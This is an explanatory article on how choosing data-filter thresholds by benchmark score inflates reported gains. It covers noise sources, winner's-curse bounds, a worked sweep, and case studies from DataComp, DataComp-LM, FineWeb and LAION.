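# Choosing data filter thresholds on the metric that later judges them

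## What does it mean to tune a filter on the metric that judges it?

Data curation means deciding which examples go into a machine-learning model's training set. For a language model, the raw material is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that mixes useful prose with advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Curators extract the text, remove duplicates, discard documents that look low-quality, and sometimes add other sources such as Wikipedia or books. Curators of image data do much the same with pictures and their captions.

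Nearly every one of these steps contains a number that somebody must choose. Curators usually try several values, train a model on each of the resulting data sets, and keep the value whose model scores highest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. They often then report that highest score as the gain from curation. The score is a poor measure of that gain because it was also used to choose the value, a problem that has more to do with chance than with dishonesty.

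### The curation loop

A quality filter gives each document a score. The *filter threshold* is the score below which the curator drops a document, and the *retention rate* is the share of the pool that remains. *The data-quality illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular version for text. The curator trains a classifier to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web text, scores every document in the pool with it, and keeps the top fraction *k*. If C(*s*) is the share of the pool that scores *s* or less, the filter keeps every document for which C(*s*) is at least 1 − *k*.

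Setting a threshold therefore also sets the retention rate, and vice versa, but the threshold that gives a particular rate depends on the scorer. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines an image filter that keeps a picture and its caption if they lie close enough together under CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common space. Keeping the top 30% of one pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs required a similarity cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another.

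To build a text filter, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained fastText, a light and fast text classifier, on about 400,000 documents. Half were either instructions with answers or well-rated posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and half were random web pages. They scored a pool of web text with this classifier and kept the top 10% of documents. They then trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on these documents, using 138 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a fixed training recipe, and measured its benchmark scores. They did the same with the top 15% and the top 20%.

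| Retention rate | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

CORE is an average over 22 language tasks, scaled here so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the same kind of average over the whole suite. MMLU is accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 10%.

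A set of runs like this, which differ only in one curation setting, is a *sweep*, and the score used to choose the setting is the *selection metric*. CORE and MMLU are highest with the strictest filter. The average over all tasks is highest at 15%, but only by a tenth of a point. That margin is too small to matter, though it shows that the winner can depend on the metric. Many curators run their sweeps on a *proxy model*, a small model that they train with little compute to compare data sets before a large training run. The test models in this sweep were as large as the final one but saw only about a twentieth as much text.

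Curators tune other settings in the same way. In data pruning, researchers look for a small subset of a labeled data set that trains a model nearly as well as the full set does. They choose the size of the subset, and some also choose how many of the hardest examples to discard first, because these are often mislabeled. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) lists an "optimal" cut-off for discarding hard examples for every data set at every *pruning rate*, the share of the data set removed. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the cut-off is zero at pruning rates of 30% and 50%, 10% at 70% and 80%, and 30% at 90%.

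Source proportions are another such setting. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar material, CORE rose by 2.2 points for C4, an older web data set, and fell by 1.6 points for an early version of their own filtered text. Tuning several settings at once multiplies the number of candidates, which makes it more likely that one of them will score well by chance.

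### What goes into a reported gain

Suppose a curator reports that filtered data beats a baseline by three points. Comparing against a *random baseline*, a training set of the same size drawn at random from the same pool, separates the filter's merit from the effect of having less data. But even then, the three-point gain can have several causes.

It helps to define the true score of a data recipe as the average it would reach over endless fresh training runs and endless fresh questions of the same kind. Then, for any one candidate:

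reported score = true score + run-to-run noise + question-sampling noise

The two noise terms are luck. A difference in true score between the filtered data and the baseline is real, but it may be general or specific to certain tasks. A general improvement shows up on many kinds of task, including ones the curator never looked at, while a *task-specific gain* is limited to the chosen benchmark's tasks. Testing on new questions of the same kind would reveal luck, but a task-specific gain would persist, so distinguishing it from a general improvement requires different kinds of task.

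Filters can produce narrow gains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models do less well on code and mathematics than on language tasks, and attribute this to their own focus on language understanding. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top fractions of a web pool. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school questions, generally rose as the filter tightened, and it rose highest when the ARC-Easy data served as the trusted documents. They also measured how well each model predicted the text of the trusted documents. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, these predictions improved at first and then worsened, and for two of those sets the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting the text than no filter did. The result shows that a filter can raise one sensible measure of quality while lowering another, and that a curator who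 watches only the first will not notice. It does not prove that the ARC-Easy gain was narrow, because predicting trusted text is not a measure of general ability either.

One kind of luck is run-to-run noise. Two models trained with the same recipe but different random starting weights and a different random draw of data will not score the same. Scores also vary within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of models with a billion parameters ranged over 1.7 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, across the last 30 saved checkpoints of training. They also trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also fluctuated more between these models, so checkpoint noise can be used to gauge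 the other two kinds and takes almost no extra compute to measure. CORE should be steadier than ARC-Challenge alone because it averages many tasks. Still, it is unclear whether the 1.2 CORE points between the 10% and 15% filters exceed the noise, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between random seeds.

Question-sampling noise arises because a benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another equally good set would have given a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. The number A gets right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a lead of two is very little evidence that B is better, even if each model would always give the same answer to the same question. Training with more seeds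 cannot reveal this noise, because the resulting models are all tested on the same questions.

Part of the noise from the choice of questions cancels in a sweep, because every candidate answers the same questions and an easy set raises all their scores alike. The choice of questions can affect which candidate wins only through questions that happen to suit one candidate better than another. Wang finds that in question-by-question comparisons of two models, the noise from the models' varying predictions is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise.

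### Selection bias and contamination

Before the curator compares the candidates, each one's reported score is right on average. The curator then picks the candidate with the highest score, and a high score is evidence of both merit and good luck. *Selection bias* is the expected amount by which the winner's reported score exceeds its true score because the curator picked it for scoring high. In symbols, if S(*t*) is the reported score at threshold *t*, μ(*t*) is the true score, and *w* is the threshold with the highest S, the bias is the expected value of S(*w*) − μ(*w*).

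*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) distinguishes two effects of noise. It can lead a researcher to choose a model that is not the best one, and it inflates the score of whichever model the researcher chooses. A curator may well choose the right filter threshold and still overestimate its benefit.

The standard protection is to use two sets of examples. A *validation set* is used to compare candidates, and a *test set* is used only to measure the winner after the choice is final. (Some authors swap the two names.) A curator who picks a threshold by its benchmark score and then reports that score is presenting a validation set as a test set. A *held-out metric* is a score that the curator did not use to pick the setting.

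The classic treatment is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They examined the practice of tuning settings once on all the available data, then splitting the same data into training and test parts to measure performance. They write that the settings keep a partial "memory" of the examples that later form the test part. On all thirteen of their data sets, this procedure gave a lower error estimate than repeating the tuning inside each training part, even though they tuned only two settings.

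Contamination, in which test questions and their answers enter the training data, is a different fault from selection bias. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) separates exact contamination, in which a test item appears word for word, from syntactic contamination, in which it appears in altered form, for example with a phrase added in front. Selection bias can occur even when the training data contains no test questions, because the curator's choice of filter setting carries information about the test into the training set.

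A model's score can be inflated even if its training data passes a contamination check. Li and colleagues searched their filtered data for MMLU questions, deleted the matches and trained again. The score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions do not explain how well the model did. But no text search could show whether the choice of the 10% threshold inflated the score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses "contamination" more broadly, to include a field's repeated selection of methods on one popular benchmark. The comparison is reasonable, but deleting documents removes only leaked questions, so it is better to have separate terms for the two problems.

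### Why curators do it anyway

Selection bias can affect any tuning, but curation is particularly prone to it because testing each candidate requires a training run. Li and colleagues put a single run at 26 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for their smallest models and 7,300 hours for their largest. At the scale of the sweep above, a run takes 3,700 hours, so testing three thresholds takes about 11,000 hours, and using five seeds for each would take about 55,000.

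Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, were more careful than most and trained two models for every version of their data, each with its own seed and random subset. In all, they trained over 70 models and used an estimated 80,000 H100 hours. To save time, they cut large benchmarks to 1,000 questions. At 50% accuracy, the choice of questions alone gives a single benchmark score a standard error of about 1.6 points, before accounting for any comparison of candidates on the same questions. Smaller proxy models need less compute, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate, the size of each training step, reversed the ranking of two data sets.

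Many standard data sets also lack a ready-made validation split. CIFAR-10 has only training and test images. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, has an official test set, but its maintainers withhold the labels, so in practice researchers use the validation split as the test set, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out. Even when a data set has a validation split, researchers may merge it into the training data. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* does this with the 90,000-image validation split of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, which leaves only the test images outside the training pool.

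This problem can be avoided. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) set aside a tenth of the training pool, chose its settings on that tenth, and returned it to the pool before selecting the final subset.

Curators have good reason to tune a filter on a benchmark, because they must set the threshold somehow and the alternatives are weak. Wang and colleagues observe that neither theory nor intuition gives much guidance on how hard to filter, which is why data teams at the leading AI companies routinely train small models to find out. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality are also of limited use for spotting good training text. No single threshold is correct in every case, since Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, report that the best filter changes with the size of the model and the length of training,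 to the point where using no filter works best.

The curator wants a model that will be useful to many people on many tasks. Nobody can measure that directly, and a broad benchmark is often the best available stand-in. Tuning on it may well find a better threshold than guessing would. The mistake is to then report the winning score as the size of the improvement.

The choice of stand-in metric also determines what counts as quality. Hong and colleagues note that the makers of large image data sets chose their CLIP thresholds to optimize scores on particular benchmarks. In their audit, the resulting filter discarded data associated with LGBTQ+ people and with older women at higher rates, a disparity that image-classification accuracy does not measure.

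A curator who has two metrics can tune a filter on one and report results on the other. *MetaCurate* (2026) does this with a filter for the recorded attempts of coding agents. It tunes the filter to agree with a judge's preferences and keeps SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, entirely out of the search. As agreement rose from 0.845 to 0.912, the share of benchmark tasks that the trained model solved rose from 62.4% to 64.0%. The gain is modest and the comparison covers only four versions of the filter, but none of the gain comes from picking the filter by its benchmark score.

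## Why does the winning threshold score higher than it deserves?

The amount of luck to expect in a sweep's winning score depends mainly on how many settings the curator compared, how noisy each score is, and how much the settings' true scores differ.

### The winner's luck

Number the settings in a sweep from 1 to k, and write the score of setting j as

Y_j = m_j + e_j

where m_j is its true score and e_j is the sum of its two noise terms, which averages zero. If w is the setting with the highest Y, the selection bias is the expected value of e_w.

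To see that this value is positive, let b be the setting with the highest true score. Because w won the sweep, Y_w is at least as large as Y_b, which rearranges to

e_w ≥ e_b + (m_b − m_w)

Noise doesn't affect which setting is b, so e_b averages zero. No setting has a higher true score than b, so the bracket is never negative. The winner's noise therefore averages more than zero unless b is certain to win. By the same inequality, the winning score overstates the winner's true score, on average, by at least as much as the true score the curator loses by picking a setting worse than b.

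There is also a ceiling. The winner's noise cannot exceed M, the largest of the k noise terms, so a limit on the expected value of M is enough. For any positive number λ, exp(λM) is no larger than the sum of exp(λe_1), …, exp(λe_k). If each noise term is normal with standard deviation s, each of these k quantities has expected value exp(λ²s²/2), so exp(λM) has an expected value of at most k·exp(λ²s²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms gives

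E[M] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λs²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln k)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln k). This bound holds whether or not the noise terms are independent.

When all the settings are equally good, the winner is simply the luckiest one. If the noise is also independent, the inflation is exactly the expected maximum of k normal draws:

| Settings compared | Expected inflation | Ceiling s√(2 ln k) | Inflation in points if s = 0.6 |
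|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s | 1.48s | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 1.79s | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.15s | 0.92 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 2.80s | 1.35 |
| 200 | 2.75s | 3.26s | 1.65 |

The winning score's inflation rises quickly over the first few settings tried and slowly after that. Trying 200 settings instead of 5 takes 40 times as much work and produces 2.4 times as much inflation.

### An old result under several names

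The three-setting case appears in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. The paper shows that the analyst should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. If three projects are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the chosen project looks, on average, 0.85 better than it is.

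*The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding, the setting that gave the "winner's curse" its name. When several companies estimate the value of one oil field, the company that overestimates most tends to win the auction. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. That gap shows how widely the bids differed, but it doesn't by itself show that the winners overpaid. Classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 are more direct evidence, since the average winning bid was $10.01.

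Cawley and Talbot brought the point to machine learning, where researchers had valued selection criteria that are right on average at every setting. Cawley and Talbot argued that low variance matters at least as much, because a criterion that is right on average can still peak at the wrong setting on the one sample a researcher has. The bias they measured on their thirteen data sets ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and in many cases it was about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

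### A worked example

The following sweep is invented, but its numbers are of a realistic size. The standard deviation of the noise in each score is 0.6.

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| No filter | 40.5 |
| Threshold 1 (loosest) | 41.0 |
| Threshold 2 | 41.6 |
| Threshold 3 | 42.3 |
| Threshold 4 | 41.9 |
| Threshold 5 (strictest) | 41.2 |

The curator picks threshold 3 and reports a gain of 42.3 − 40.5 = 1.8 points.

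We can judge that number by comparing the spread among the thresholds with the spread that noise alone would produce. The five filtered scores have a mean of 41.6 and a variance of 0.275. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 has a variance of 0.36, so it accounts for all the variation. The best estimate is that all five thresholds are equally good, with a true score near 41.6 and a gain of 1.1. The remaining 0.7 of the winner's measured gain matches what the formula gives for five equal settings, 1.16 × 0.6. The match is this close only because the example is tidy. Across many sweeps like this one, the winner's luck would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

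The scores' rise to a peak and subsequent fall is only weak evidence of a real optimum, because five equally good thresholds would produce a single-peaked pattern (counting steady rises and steady falls) in 16 of the 120 possible orderings, or 13% of the time. The thresholds may still differ, since five runs are too few to rule out real differences as large as the noise. If such differences exist, the true gain from threshold 3 is probably between 1.1 and 1.8.

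Filtering probably helps in this example, though even the gain of 1.1 is uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.66, and most of that comes from the baseline, which the curator trained only once. More baseline runs would make the estimate more precise than testing a sixth threshold would.

### What makes the bias smaller

A setting that is clearly better than the rest needs no luck to win. Smith and Winkler (2007) quantify this in a correction to their earlier paper, whose printed figures had made the bias fade too fast. They take three options whose true values lie a fixed gap apart and whose estimates have a standard deviation of one:

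| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

At a gap of one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best option nearly three-quarters of the time but still overstates its value by about half a standard deviation. The original paper put this overstatement at 0.22.

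Testing the candidates on the same questions correlates the noise in their scores. If the candidates are equally good and the noise has correlation ρ between every pair, the winner's inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent noise, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Overlapping training sets can add to the correlation. A 15% filter keeps all the documents that a 10% filter built on the same scores keeps, and they make up two-thirds of its total. Oddities in those documents affect both models. But overlap also makes the true scores of neighbouring thresholds more similar, so a clear winner is less likely. Overall, overlap could increase or reduce the bias.

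Training each candidate with r seeds divides the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise by √r but does not change the question-sampling noise. Suppose the 0.6 in the example combines run-to-run noise of 0.5 with question-sampling noise of 0.33. Four seeds per threshold would then cut the total noise to about 0.41 and the expected inflation from 0.70 to 0.48, but would take four times the training compute.

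### What makes it larger

Comparing more settings inflates the winner's score further and can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier, one with a single adjustable width for all the input features and one with a separate width for each. On a heart-disease data set with 13 features, the version with separate widths had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better). But its error on fresh test data was higher, 22.8% against 16.7%, because the extra widths let it fit chance patterns in the sample.

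Choosing the metric after seeing the results inflates the winning score in the same way as testing more thresholds. Five thresholds and four metrics give 20 combinations, and the best of 20 independent scores is inflated by 1.87s on average, compared with 1.16s for the best of five. Metrics usually agree to some extent, so the real figure lies between the two. A curator who reports only the benchmark on which the filter looks best has still made this larger comparison.

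Picking the best checkpoint inflates the score in the same way. If the 1.7-point range that Heineman and colleagues found on ARC-Challenge was spread evenly around the average, reporting the best checkpoint would add about 0.85 points without any change to the data.

Some settings may also have noisier scores than others, and the noisiest then has the best chance of an extreme score. *Decision System Engineering* notes that when estimates have different biases, the winner is selected partly for its bias. The formula above also assumes that the curator fixed the list of settings in advance. Choosing the next threshold based on earlier scores requires a different analysis.

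### How noisy benchmarks are

All of this depends on s, which a curator has to estimate. The question-sampling part follows from the number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, in percentage points:

| Questions | One model's accuracy | Difference between two models, separate questions | Difference, same questions (typical) |
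|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The last column is smaller because of *paired comparison*, which compares two models question by question. In general, the variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the covariance positive. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores. If two equally good models differ on 200 of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is √200, or about 14 questions, which is 1.4 points instead of 2.2.

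Wang compared many pairs of models and derived a rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of one model's own accuracy. The typical values in the table come from this rule. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that an unpaired comparison needs a lead of 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing while also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

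The s in the formula should be the standard deviation of the noise that candidates do not share, because only that noise can decide the winner. It equals the paired standard error divided by √2, which is about 1.1 points for a typical benchmark of 1,000 questions. A curator who compares five equally good filters on such a benchmark should expect the winner to score about 1.3 points too high, before counting any further variation between training runs.

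Measuring that variation requires training runs. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random starting weights. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds for eight of their benchmark set-ups. The question-sampling column gives standard errors calculated from their 95% intervals, and the last column gives the seed noise alone multiplied by the factor of 1.16.

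| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Seed noise | Question-sampling error | Inflation, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (story endings) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
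| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 1.29 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 2.50 |

Madaan and colleagues observe that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval, but that interval extends about two standard errors to each side. Compared with one standard error, seed noise is larger on standard MMLU and slightly larger on TriviaQA. These figures for seed noise probably understate the noise in a curation sweep, because all ten models saw the same data in the same order.

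By this measure, some differences in real sweeps are too large for seed noise to explain. Li and colleagues' 10% filter beat their 20% filter by five points on MMLU, while a seed noise of 0.57 implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the difference between two runs. The comparison is rough because Madaan and colleagues' models were still scoring at chance on MMLU, and scores may vary more when a model has just begun to beat chance.

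Seed noise also depends on the question format. In the standard format, the model picks the letter of an answer. Seed noise falls by more than half on the same questions in the cloze format, which scores the model on which answer text it gives the highest probability. Madaan and colleagues also suggest replacing accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, this raises the ratio of the mean score to the seed noise from 46 to 382. However, a metric that barely changes can have a high ratio even if it doesn't separate good models from bad ones.

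Heineman and colleagues address that gap by dividing the largest difference between comparable models by the noise between checkpoints, after scaling both by the average score. For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio was 40 on HellaSwag but only 0.88 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, so the whole spread between models on MBPP was smaller than one standard deviation of checkpoint noise. At seven billion parameters, the MBPP ratio rose to 5. A benchmark that is useless for comparing filters on a small proxy model may therefore work well on a larger one.

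Scores on very small benchmarks are even noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. The scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about three points.

The ratio between training noise and sampling noise varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance. A curator who reports only the error bar calculated from the number of questions may therefore leave out the larger source of noise.

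### A winner that did not survive a rerun

The clearest test of a winning recipe is to run it again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, a study of 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the training problems fixed and varied the recipe: which mathematical topics to train together, whether to mix them or teach them one after another, and which to teach first. A search over recipes picks its winner in the same way as a search over filter thresholds, although the study did not vary a filter.

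One experiment compared the two orders for each of six pairs of topics, using three seeds per order and adding up the accuracy on both topics. The standard error of a comparison was 0.019, and the design could reliably detect a difference of 0.054. The largest difference exceeded that limit, with algebra-first trailing combinatorics-first by 0.062. In two reruns of the same protocol, algebra-first led by 0.010 in the first and trailed by 0.015 in the second, about a quarter of the original difference.

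Seed noise alone does not explain this well. If order made no difference to any of the six pairs, the largest difference would average about 0.032, half of what Chen and colleagues first saw. They found that results varied more between repetitions of the whole experiment than the seeds within one repetition had suggested. The three results for algebra and combinatorics have a standard deviation of 0.036, even though each is an average over three seeds. The median standard deviation for the other five pairs was 0.008. These estimates are crude because most rest on two repetitions, but they fit the idea that a search tends to select its noisiest candidate. A curator who estimates s from seeds within one experiment could likewise set it too low.

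More testing removes only part of this noise. Chen and colleagues attribute 86% of the variance between seeds within one experiment to sampling only four answers per problem. Sampling 16 would cut the standard deviation of a single score from 0.014 to 0.009 without any retraining, but it would do little to reduce the variation between repetitions.

Some of their effects did replicate. When half the training examples wrote answers as numerals and the other half spelled them out, training on the two halves mixed together led to lower scores on spelled-out answers than training on the spelled-out half last. The difference was 0.099 in the original experiment, and 0.126 and 0.083 in two repetitions with new splits of the data.

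Chen and colleagues also state a general result, Proposition 1, about the margin between the best and worst observed scores among m recipes whose noise has standard deviation σ. If the true scores span a range Δ, they put the expected margin at no less than Δ plus about 2σ√(2 ln m). When all the recipes are equal, Δ is zero and the result is correct for large m. The factor of two arises because the best recipe had good luck and the worst had bad luck. In the invented sweep above, the average gap between the best and worst of five equal thresholds would be 1.4 points from noise alone, and the observed gap was 1.3. Chen and colleagues also state that a repeat of the whole search over equal recipes would pick the same winner only once in m times, which is one time in five for that sweep.

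For a search of a given size, however, the sum is too high when one recipe is far ahead. Suppose ten recipes have σ = 1, nine with a true score of 0 and one with a true score of 20. The best recipe is practically certain to win, so its noise averages zero. Noise distorts only the worst score, which averages about 1.5 below the true score of the nine equal recipes. The expected margin is therefore about 21.5. Adding the full effect of noise on ten equal recipes, about 3.1, would give 23.1. If another recipe were also far behind the rest, noise would not change the expected margin.

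The proof sketch covers equal recipes, then relies on the fact that unequal true scores can only widen the observed spread. This fact shows only that the expected margin is at least as large as the spread from noise alone. The margin is also at least Δ, so the safe lower limit is the larger of the two numbers, not their sum. A curator therefore cannot work out a discount from the size of the search alone. A threshold that barely beats 49 others may have won entirely by luck, while one that leads them all by many times the noise needs almost no correction.

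## How were the thresholds of well-known web data sets chosen?

The thresholds of the best-known public web data sets were typically chosen by comparing only a handful of candidates, with one or two models trained for each, and the final results were reported on the same benchmarks used to make the choice. These results are strong evidence that filtering helps, but much weaker evidence about where the threshold should be, because the best candidate's lead over the next is often no larger than the noise.

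Most of the evidence on images comes from *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that fixes the pool of image-text pairs, the training code and the compute, and leaves only the choice of training set open. *DataComp-LM* later did the same for text. The table shows how each team chose its thresholds, with gaps in percentage points.

| Data set | Cut-offs compared | Selection metric | Scores or runs per cut-off | Gain over no such filter | Lead over next-best cut-off |
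|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, 1.28 billion pairs | top 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% | average of 38 tasks | one score | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| DataComp, 12.8 billion pairs | top 20, 25, 30% | average of 38 tasks | one score | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| DataComp-LM | top 10, 15, 20% | CORE | one score | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| FineWeb, share of short lines | 0.5, 0.67, 0.69 | average of eight benchmarks | two runs | not given separately | 0.07 |
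| FineWeb-Edu | minimum scores on a 0–5 scale | average of eight benchmarks | two runs | 4 on MMLU, 11 on ARC | shown only in a chart |

### LAION's 0.3 and 0.28

LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open image-text data, made the CLIP cut-off popular. For LAION-400M, released in 2021, its researchers dropped every image-text pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. They chose this value by looking at examples rather than by using a benchmark, so the choice didn't inflate any benchmark score, but there was also no evidence that 0.3 was better than nearby values. For the larger LAION-2B, they kept English pairs with a similarity above 0.28.

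Gadre and colleagues later tested both values on their own pools, using the same version of CLIP and an English filter. The looser cut-off scored 1.1 points higher on the 38-task average with a pool of 12.8 million pairs and 1.6 points higher with 128 million. With 1.28 billion it scored 0.1 points lower, so neither value was consistently better.

LAION's English filter could matter more than its cut-off. The cut-off of 0.28 would keep about 30% of the pool on its own, and the English filter reduces that to about 10%. With the 1.28-billion pool, training on the top 30% in any language gave an average score of 52.7, compared with 50.1 for LAION's rule. The difference shrank to 0.2 points with the 12.8-billion pool.

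### DataComp's top 30%

DataComp's main sweep used a larger version of CLIP to score the pairs. Each model trained on as many pairs as the pool contained, counting repeats, so a model trained on the top 30% went through its data a little over three times. The next table gives the 38-task average for three pool sizes. Its last column gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

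| Share kept | 12.8 million | 128 million | 1.28 billion | ImageNet, 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 27.7 | 48.6 | 52.8 |
| 20% | 15.1 | 32.2 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| 30% | 17.3 | 32.8 | 52.9 | 57.8 |
| 40% | 16.8 | 32.7 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| 50% | 16.0 | 31.5 | 52.8 | 54.8 |
| 100% | 13.3 | 25.8 | 43.7 | 45.9 |

These tables list one score per filter and no error bars, but other experiments in *DataComp* allow two rough estimates of the noise. For the first, Gadre and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the 1.28-billion pool. Subsets of 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% gave average scores of 44.2, 43.3, 43.4 and 44.2, against 43.7 for the whole pool. A random tenth of the data should not produce a better model than the whole pool. If these five recipes are about equally good, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. ImageNet scores fell steadily as the subsets shrank,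 from 45.9 to 42.6, so the average may be noisier than ImageNet alone. Five of the 38 tasks in the average probably contribute to the noise, since every model scored close to chance on them. Gadre and colleagues checked the average without those five, found no substantial difference in their results, and kept the five tasks in.

The other estimate comes from two filters that are almost the same. With the smaller version of CLIP, a similarity cut-off of 0.3 keeps 258 million pairs and the "top 20%" keeps 257 million. Their averages were 50.5 and 51.5. A one-point difference between two runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 for each, though a single pair of runs is thin evidence. (With the two smaller pools the same filters differed by 0.3 and 0.0.)

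Together, the estimates put the noise in a difference between two filters at between 0.6 and 1 point. The 9.2-point gain from filtering is at least nine times the noise. The sweep also shows fairly clearly that a retention rate of 10% is too strict, since it loses more than four points. But rates of 30%, 40% and 50% score within 0.1 points of one another, and 20% scores only 0.8 points lower. Gadre and colleagues apply a similar standard elsewhere in the paper. When they used LAION's rule to compare their pool with LAION-2B, the averages were 50.1 and 48.9, and they called the two sources comparable.

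Scores on individual tasks vary more with the cut-off than the average does. ImageNet scores are higher with strict filters and drop by three points between 30% and 50%. On tasks that match pictures with captions, scores keep rising slightly as the filter loosens, from 45.5 at 20% to 46.9 at 50%. The flat average partly hides this trade-off, and the choice of threshold can depend on how a curator weighs the tasks.

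With the full 12.8-billion pool, Gadre and colleagues compared only three thresholds, keeping 20%, 25% or 30% of the pairs, understandably, since one run occupies 512 GPUs for 81 hours. The 30% filter had the highest average score, 65.0, against 63.7 for 25% and 63.6 for 20%. On ImageNet, the 25% filter scored 76.8 and the 30% filter 76.4. The 25% and 30% training sets share five-sixths of the larger one's pairs. The 1.3-point lead in the average might be real, but it is only between one and two standard deviations if the noise is like that of the smaller pool.

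The best cut-off also changed with longer training. On the smallest pool, with ten times as many training steps, keeping the top 40% scored 20.7, while keeping the top 30% scored 18.8, below the unfiltered pool's 19.6. "Top 30%" is therefore a result for one training budget, and even there the best cut-off is better described as somewhere from 20% to 50%.

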